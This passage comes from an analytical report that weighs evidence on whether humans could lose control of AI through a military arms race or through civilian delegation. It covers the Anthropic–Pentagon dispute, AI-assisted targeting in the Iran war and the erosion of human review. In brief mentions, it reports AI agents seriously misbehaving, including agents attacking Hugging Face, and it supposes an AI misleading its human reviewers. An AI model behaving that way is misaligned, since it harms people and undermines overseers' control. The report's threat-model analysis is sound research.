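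| A general model makes a large jump in hacking (2026) | 0.75–0.9 | 0.7–0.85 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Private defenders get that model first (2026) | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.5–1 |
| A lab's agents seriously misbehave (2026) | 0.7–0.8 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.9–1.1 |
| A model far ahead on military tasks only | 0.2–0.4 | 0.05–0.15 | 1.3–8 |
| A lab's best model reserved for the state for six months | 0.25–0.45 | 0.05–0.1 | 2.5–9 |
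| The military permission gap shrinks faster than the business one | 0.4–0.6 | 0.15–0.3 | 1.3–4 |

If no lab is known to have reserved its best model for the state by the end of 2028, the ratio is about 0.6 to 0.8. This favors the civilian pathway only slightly, because a government could hide such an arrangement.

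## Partnerships between AI labs and governments

A lab that reserved its best model for the government would need an agreement with it, and the leading American labs already have several. The existence of these agreements does little to distinguish a civilian route from a military one, because governments need them for office software as well as for war. Analysts can learn more from the terms, which outsiders seldom see, though lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon have made many of them public.

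### The main agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) says the contracts were meant to speed up the department's adoption of advanced AI for national security problems. According to TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI* (2025), the office particularly wanted AI agents, and xAI would offer its chatbot Grok to federal agencies generally.

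These sums are small for the labs. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, but at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $200 million in little more than a day.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) documents Anthropic's dealings with the government in unusual detail. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 the company agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, to supply Claude to the executive branch, Congress and the courts. Civilian use became widespread, and the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange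 Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the agencies that cut off access when President Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before approving it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. A defence ministry that wants to rely on a model in battle can run much the same tests as a body that wants to protect the public, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

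In 2026 the American government widened its military partnerships. The Pentagon signed deals with Nvidia, SpaceX and others around the start of May, according to *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* (Jain, 2026). In June Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

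### Why both pathways predict partnerships

*AI 2027* forecasts that in early 2026 the Defense Department "quietly but significantly begins scaling up contracting OpenBrain directly" for hacking, data analysis and research. FutureSearch compares this with Anthropic's $200 million contract, and the comparison is fair. But partnerships also appear in scenarios where nobody expects AI to decide a war. In one ending of CFG's "Plateau", where AI progress stalls, the firms that survive a crash in AI shares are those with "deep integration into enterprise and government". In the other ending, criminals use freely available models for a wave of hacking, and AI companies work with officials to stop them.

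The civilian-delegation pathway requires some of these agreements. Kulveit and colleagues expect officials to come to rely on AI to draft and interpret the law, which can't happen until someone has bought the AI for them. Governments also have reason to help labs guard against theft on either pathway, because a stolen model is a commercial loss as well as a military one.

Partnerships between AI labs and governments are weak evidence on whether people might lose control of AI by a civilian or a military route. They are also weak evidence on whether people will lose control at all, since a government that kept AI under control would probably buy it too, and would have to test it.

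### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had always limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude. By January 2026 its military terms were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive hacking, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence gathering. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

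The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law predated what AI can do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

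Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if Amodei refused. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Alternatively, Hegseth might treat Anthropic as indispensable rather than dangerous and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

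Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

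OpenAI had announced its own deal on the day of the break. *Our agreement with the Department of War* shows that the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates their safety filters. OpenAI (2026) also named three red lines: the models may not be used for domestic mass surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab.

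On paper, these limits resemble the ones that Anthropic lost its contract over, but they may not bind anyone. The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, points out that the contract relies on Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. If that reading is right, the protection comes mainly from keeping the model in the cloud under OpenAI's filters.

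Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

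The appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the second law, ruled the other way. In April it refused to suspend the designation because the judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has it. The two findings are compatible, because a company that cannot change a model it has delivered can still train a new one to refuse. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals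 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but other agencies may still buy Claude.

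Neither side has cut all ties. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos in the spring, according to news reports that Lin cites. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out only "war activities", supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

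### Arms race, procurement or politics

A government that thought AI would decide its next war would not want a company choosing which military uses to allow. Michael's remarks fit this reading. Gairola (2026) reports that in March Michael wanted a partner who would "work with me on autonomous". In November he complained that Anthropic barred battlefield management and weapons development. The threat to compel supply also has a parallel in *AI 2027*, where the government threatens to use the same act to pool the country's AI resources.

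Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied in February that the department wanted autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. The denial is weak evidence, because it would be easy to make even if it were false. The OpenAI contract is stronger evidence that the Pentagon did not want such weapons, because a model confined to the cloud is a poor replacement for Claude if the aim was to put AI in charge of weapons.

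Michael traces the trouble to purchasing. He told Pirate Wires that he found 25 pages of things he could not do with Anthropic's model, including planning missile strikes, and thought the contract better suited to an insurance company. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, describes defence leaders' alarm when they realised how much they depended on Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces cannot run critical operations on a product whose maker reserves control over lawful uses. Any large buyer might feel the same about a supplier it could not replace, with or without a foreign rival. This explanation predicts that the Pentagon would turn to other suppliers, and in May it signed deals with other companies.

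Procurement does not explain the punishment, however, because a dissatisfied customer can let a contract lapse. The Pentagon instead turned to a rarely used law, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observes, and Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

Domestic politics explains that part better. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". David Sacks, an official, had long accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers to win favourable regulation, and Fortune (2026) reported two days before the ban that he might welcome a blacklisting. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that the decision had come before the reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.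 The best-known signatories served Democratic presidents, so they are hardly neutral, but their claim is supported by the fact that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he signed it.

Politics may not fully explain Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk either. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, thezvi reports, citing unnamed sources, that Trump meant his order to calm the quarrel and that Hegseth then escalated it on his own. If that is true, the designation is poor evidence of settled government policy.

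The former officials cite competition with China as a reason not to lose access to Anthropic's models. The Pentagon's four-page justification, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises it, instead concerns possible sabotage, restrictive terms and Anthropic's hostility in the press. The arms-race pathway depends on rivalry between states, and in this dispute that rivalry was an argument for keeping the supplier.

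The demand to allow all lawful uses is somewhat more likely under the arms-race pathway, with a likelihood of perhaps 0.5–0.7, compared with 0.3–0.5 under the civilian one. Starting from military-to-civilian odds of 1:2, that puts the military share between 33% and 54%. The blacklisting adds little evidence because politics is enough to explain it. If anything, it points slightly away from an arms race, since a government racing a rival should be reluctant to deny its own armed forces one of the best models available. Treating the whole affair as proof of an arms race therefore wrongly combines two separate events.

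### Terms that could separate the pathways

A contract that let a model select and attack targets without human review would be evidence for the arms-race pathway over the civilian one, because office work does not require such a term. An "all lawful uses" clause is weaker evidence. It permits whatever law and Pentagon policy permit, so the Pentagon could widen the permitted uses of every supplier's model by relaxing Directive 3000.09, without amending any contract. An analyst should therefore look at the directive, which is public, and not only at the contracts, which mostly are not. Outsiders know these terms only because OpenAI published an extract and Anthropic went to court.

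So far the Pentagon has avoided exclusive deals. It gave four labs the same contract ceiling in 2025 and added suppliers in 2026, and Michael calls reliance on one partner irresponsible. A careful buyer of office software would also use several suppliers, and so would an army that feared losing one in wartime. A contract that stopped a leading lab from serving anyone except the state would be much stronger evidence of a military route, because it would cost the lab most of its revenue and no government would find better office software worth that. Outsiders would also find out quickly, because businesses would lose access. Such a contract would amount to reserving the lab's best model for the state, so an analyst should not count the two as separate evidence.

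Secrecy is harder to interpret. OpenAI's agreement covers classified systems, but security agencies classify much routine work. The early stages of an arms race might also leave no trace, as with the secret project in CFG's "Arms race". A change in what a lab discloses is more useful evidence than secrecy itself. If a company that used to announce its defence contracts stopped doing so while the Pentagon's spending on commercial models kept growing, it would be reasonable to suspect hidden work. But companies also conceal terms from competitors, so the evidence would still be modest.

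Compulsion would be easier to see. Fortune (2026) noted during the dispute that forcing a company to make a product, rather than hand over information, comes close to nationalising it. Use of the Defense Production Act would not be enough evidence by itself, since presidents have also used it to obtain ventilators and baby formula. An order that forced a lab to supply a model or computing power to the armed forces would be stronger evidence. The lab would probably sue, as Anthropic did, and the order would become public. Hegseth's threat is much weaker evidence, because he then shut the company out instead. Compulsion would also be weaker evidence in China, where the National Intelligence Law of 2017 already obliges organisations to support state intelligence work.

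The balance between office work and operations shows most directly what a military wants from AI. Drafting, translation and document searches resemble what companies buy, while planning and commanding operations do not. American forces have already used Claude operationally, in the war with Iran. Comparing spending or the decisions involved is more informative than counting users, because a million people drafting memos on GenAI.mil may matter less than one model in a command post. Published contracts describe their purposes too broadly to show this balance, and operational uses are the most likely to be classified.

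The table gives rough likelihoods for the broad and narrower signals. Hindsight may affect the figures for events marked 2025 or 2026. The other figures refer to what outsiders would learn by the end of 2028.

| Indicator | Likelihood if military | Likelihood if civilian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs hold defence contracts (2025) | 0.9–0.98 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.9–1.2 |
| Civilian agencies buy the same models (2025) | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–0.95 | 0.8–1 |
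| The Pentagon demands all lawful uses (2026) | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 | 1–2.3 |
| The government blacklists a leading lab (2026) | 0.1–0.15 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.5–1.5 |
| A contract allows attacks without human review | 0.3–0.5 | 0.1–0.2 | 1.5–5 |
| A leading lab may serve only the state | 0.15–0.3 | 0.02–0.05 | 3–15 |
| A lab stops disclosing its defence contracts | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 | 1–2.3 |
| The state forces a lab to supply the armed forces | 0.2–0.4 | 0.05–0.1 | 2–8 |
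| Most military spending on lab models is for operations | 0.5–0.7 | 0.2–0.35 | 1.4–3.5 |

Exclusivity and compulsion are the most useful of these, because they have high ratios and a government would struggle to hide them. If no lab has been subject to either by the end of 2028, the ratio for each is about 0.6 to 0.9, which slightly favours the civilian pathway. A government determined to control a lab would probably use both at once, so their absence should not count twice.

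## Removal of human review in military targeting

The removal of human review in targeting should distinguish the arms-race pathway from the civilian one better than record data centre construction or defence contracts do. The arms-race pathway ends with people unable to control machines that fight, so at some point people must stop checking what the machines are about to attack. The civilian pathway can run to its end while officers still approve every strike. The indicator works only if analysts can tell an actual removal from a plan or a permission, because a contract that allows attacks without human review has no effect until an armed force carries out such an attack.

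### From detection to strike

American forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect something, analysts work out what and where it is, and someone follows it if it moves. Planners decide whether to attack it and with which weapon, a crew or a machine fires, and analysts then look at the damage. Most of this work happens long before a war if the target is a building. Staff add the site and intelligence about it to a list, where it may stay for years. All six steps may take minutes if the target is a missile launcher on the move.

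People can review at any step, but a late review may miss an early mistake. An officer who approves a strike usually sees a location, a description and a proposed weapon. If the description is wrong because nobody updated a database, someone has to go back to the pictures of the location to find the error, because even a careful reading of the file won't reveal it.

Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot attack until that person starts the action. If the human only monitors, the attack goes ahead unless that person steps in. A monitor who understands what the machine is about to do and has time to stop it has real control, but monitoring is still not human review, because nobody has to examine the target before the weapon fires.

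An officer who approves a list of targets too quickly to examine it is formally in the loop, but does little more than monitor the system. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked for bombing in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that its systems are only tools for analysts.

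An analyst cannot tell from the number of strikes alone how well people reviewed the targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In that time, one officer reviewing every target would have had about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams dividing them would have had about 29 minutes. Neither figure includes work done before the war. The analyst would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets and for how long, which armed forces rarely publish.

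### Maven and the war with Iran

How armed forces have acted in war is better evidence than what they have bought, permitted or predicted. The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the system identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planners can put a strike together by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

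Accounts differ on how much the AI proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, which Palantir had built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

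On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Bloomberg reported that 123 children were killed, while Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. A United Nations-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

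The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so most public information about AI's role comes from unnamed officials. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. Officials who later spoke to Bloomberg gave AI a larger role, saying that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nothing made public so far shows that an AI system chose the school.

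These accounts can all be true. The original mistake was human and had a precedent in 1999, when the American government blamed an outdated map for its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI may have reduced the chance of catching the more recent mistake. A comparison of new and old satellite images could have exposed it, but military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one. If staff skipped that step because they thought the software would do it, human review had shrunk even though a person approved the strike. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

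Staff also had more to check, with less time and fewer people. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that hundreds of new locations had joined the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. The Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. None of these pressures required a rival with better AI, and commanders would have wanted to overwhelm Iran quickly whatever software it had. Minab is therefore good evidence that human review can weaken in war, but it does little to show that competition in AI is a cause.

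After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The tools add an automated check and leave human review in place, although staff may come to rely on them as they did on the earlier tools. OpenAI also responded to its agents' attack on Hugging Face with a technical fix, so this kind of response is consistent with either a civilian or a military pathway.

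### Evidence from other armed forces

The Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* say they always leave the final strike decision to a person. Ukraine's army may have more reason than most to drop human review, because it is fighting for the country's survival and Russian jamming often cuts its drone pilots' radio links. The companies' reasons for keeping it are partly practical. One manufacturer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. But the companies do not control how soldiers use the drones.

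According to Pentagon figures first published in 2024 and given in the same article, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy was below 30%. Newer versions may be much more accurate.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, can search for and select targets by itself. That would be the clearest case of an attack without human review, but the claim comes from Russia's enemy. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The investigation* notes that Israel used AI to produce far more targets in Gaza, against an opponent with no comparable technology. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no wartime evidence about how its officers would use AI.

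President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but gives no examples. For the arms-race pathway, beliefs about rivals may matter more than the facts, because an army may drop its own safeguards if it thinks a rival has done so.

### Project Agincourt and the weapons on order

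Hegseth launched Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to bring the armed forces' scattered drone work under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating, and the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

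For now the command is only a plan. The National Law Review explains that the president can create it under existing law, but the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The army has gone further than the other services in setting out its plans. It wants to speed up the arrival of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and "fires", the military term for artillery, rockets and missiles, by fiscal year 2028.

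These purchases do not show that anyone will stop reviewing targets. A rocket launcher that drives itself to its firing position is autonomous even if its crew picks every target. The project's leaders describe its mission mainly in terms of cheap unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapons.

Still, large numbers of drones create pressure to reduce review. An army with 100,000 drones in the air needs 100,000 operators if each drone must have its own, but fewer if one person can monitor many drones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt also plan to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. If the scoring rewards speed and ignores mistaken targets, weapons that wait for human approval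 will tend to lose.

Another reason hardware is a poor guide is that an army whose weapons can already act autonomously could withdraw human review overnight without buying anything. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that some American weapons have this capability and are semi-autonomous only because of policy.

There are also doubts about how well the Pentagon monitors its AI after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project in use, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*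 (2026). The division that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Such neglect is also common in civilian offices, so it is better evidence of the danger of losing control than of whether the route would be civilian or military.

### What the rules allow

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a human has to approve each attack, though many people think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS, corrected the same mistake about the directive's previous version. That version did not require a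 human in the loop, but anyone who proposed an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. The 2023 version kept a review process.

The directive covers weapons but not software that draws up lists of targets. A House committee wants to extend it to mission planning and target selection. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a defence analyst who called this a "big change". Until the directive is extended, the Pentagon can reduce the checking of Maven's suggestions without amending it.

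Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that expired by late September. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan, and no replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. A missed deadline is only weak evidence against a desperate race, because government departments miss deadlines so often.

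The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop human approval, and it requires respect for the chain of command. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An AI that starts an attack under a human monitor could meet that definition. Whether the new directive keeps the senior review will be much more informative than the order to write the directive.

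*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June as part of the annual defence bill. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its action, and take manual control if it failed. The Pentagon would record the data and logic behind the choice of targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it could still help choose nuclear targets.

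Even these safeguards let monitoring replace approval, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The safeguards may also never become law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the defence bill's future was uncertain in mid-November. But Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Jack Reed, a sponsor of the bill that the safeguards largely follow, is in line to chair the committee from January.

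By law, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees of Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, for which weapon, why and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. If the committees made the stated reasons public, they could show whether officials were responding to a rival.

### The April 2026 doctrine

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's story. The doctrine states that a human currently initiates actions, but it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

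This passage is weaker evidence than a change in the rules would be, because it comes from a chapter about the future and authorises nothing. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It added that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Pentagon's statement is about current practice, so it does not contradict the doctrine. Minab does not refute the statement either, but commanders can be in charge of a decision and still have little time to examine it.

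In this document, officials cite adversaries' progress in AI as the reason for considering full autonomy, as would be expected on the arms-race pathway. They did not release the document to the public, so it deserves more weight than their speeches about a race.

The Joint Staff describes the revision as the result of several years' work, and the revision puts more emphasis on protecting civilians. Its release weeks after the Minab strike therefore may not mean that the Pentagon reacted to a failure by planning for less review. A fair estimate of the likelihood of such a doctrine is 0.6–0.8 under the arms-race pathway and 0.35–0.55 under the civilian one. Starting from military-to-civilian odds of 1:2, this would raise the military share from 33% to between 35% and 53%.

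### Whether review would shrink anyway

AI also becomes cheaper and better under the civilian pathway, and armies could adopt it for the same reasons insurers do. An army that feared no rival might still stop having officers review targets once software made fewer mistakes than they did. This objection is largely right, so a decline in human review should not, by itself, change the relative odds of the civilian and military pathways much.

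The timing of the removal can help to separate the two pathways. On the 2024 figures, replacing human analysts with Maven would have raised wrong identifications from 16 in every 100 to 40, which an army under no pressure has little reason to accept. If software reached 90% accuracy, the same change would reduce the errors to 10, and either pathway would explain it. Anyone using this indicator should therefore compare the accuracy of machines and people when review ends. An army that removes review while its machines are still less accurate is probably in a hurry, though it may also be short of money or staff.

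Some air defences have fired without human approval for decades. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since about 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. A missile may be only seconds away, the gun covers a small area around the ship, and the crew can turn it off. Counting such weapons would suggest that human review ended long ago without any loss of control. The indicator should therefore cover only attacks on people and on places where people may be, and leave out defence against incoming missiles and drones.

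This exclusion also covers some recent orders that sound alarming. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that in November Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". But an earlier memo in the same series mainly speeds up equipment approval and leaves the rules for using the equipment unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It would be more significant if the Pentagon also began to log the time officers spend checking offensive targets as a risk of inaction.

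Commanders can also keep control with less review. Armies have long used missiles that find their own targets after launch, and commanders control them by limiting where, when and at what they are fired. Dropping review does make loss of control more likely because it removes a chance to notice a fault, and Lawfare argues that AI lets bad data cause harm at unprecedented speed and scale. But people could lose control even with every review in place if an AI system misled the reviewers.

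If major armies stopped having humans review offensive strikes, a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2 to 2 in favour of loss of control seems reasonable. The ratio should be higher if those armies could no longer fight without the AI, because commanders would then be reluctant to stop a system they knew was faulty.

### The observations that would count most

The best evidence for the arms-race pathway would be an army withdrawing human review after a known failure because a rival is faster. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills dozens of civilians and an inquiry blames the lack of review, but the defence ministry then gives the weapon more freedom because the enemy's weapons select targets in seconds. Better technology or a wish to save money would not explain that decision well. Officials can use a rival as a pretext, so the evidence would be stronger if the change came soon after the rival deployed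 a faster system. Minab is not such a case, because the Pentagon has not publicly withdrawn any review in response to it.

An army's decision to stop reviewing targets would also be informative if nothing had forced it. A drone that has lost its radio link must either select a target without an operator or give up the attack. Jamming can therefore explain autonomy in Ukraine without any race in AI, but it cannot explain why an army would let a drone choose its own human targets while the link is working.

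Evidence against the arms-race pathway would include an army restoring slow checks after a failure despite the military disadvantage, and rivals agreeing to keep people in command, which Fujimoto and Benz think is possible. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is mild evidence at most, because both governments had good reasons to want it anyway and it covers only nuclear weapons.

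The table gives rough likelihoods on the same basis as the earlier ones, and none of the rows includes air defence.

| Indicator | Likelihood if military | Likelihood if civilian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps choose targets in a war and people approve them (2026) | 0.85–0.95 | 0.75–0.9 | 0.9–1.3 |
| The Pentagon plans a command for autonomous warfare (2026) | 0.4–0.6 | 0.25–0.4 | 1–2.4 |
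| Doctrine envisages AI initiating actions under monitoring (2026) | 0.6–0.8 | 0.35–0.55 | 1.1–2.3 |
| A new directive drops the senior review of autonomous weapons | 0.3–0.5 | 0.1–0.25 | 1.2–5 |
| A major army routinely attacks people without human review | 0.4–0.6 | 0.1–0.25 | 1.6–6 |
| It does so while its machines are less accurate than its analysts | 0.25–0.45 | 0.05–0.1 | 2.5–9 |
| It withdraws review after a known failure, citing a faster rival | 0.15–0.3 | 0.02–0.05 | 3–15 |

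The last three rows overlap, so an analyst who observes more than one should use only the ratio for the most specific, rather than multiplying them. If, by the end of 2028, no major army is known to routinely attack people without human review, the ratio is about 0.4 to 0.8, and the military share in the running example falls from 33% to between 18% and 29%. The absence of such attacks would become stronger evidence against the military route with each further year, because the arms-race pathway cannot be completed without them.

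## Removal of human review in business and civilian government

The civilian-delegation pathway also requires human review to end for decisions that have serious consequences and are hard to reverse, such as who gets a loan, which supplier a factory depends on or how an agency applies the law. By contrast, a company can stop checking how an AI system words its emails without giving up any power. Most of the available data cover programming rather than these high-stakes decisions, and people can usually undo a programming mistake easily.

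### Approving, sampling and stepping in

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims. A clerk could approve each payment before it goes out, an auditor could check a sample of the week's payments, or a supervisor could watch a dashboard and step in when something looks wrong. Only the clerk's approval is human review in the strict sense, because the auditor and the supervisor may not see a payment until the money has gone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which the agent works alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible action, and then has to ask a person.

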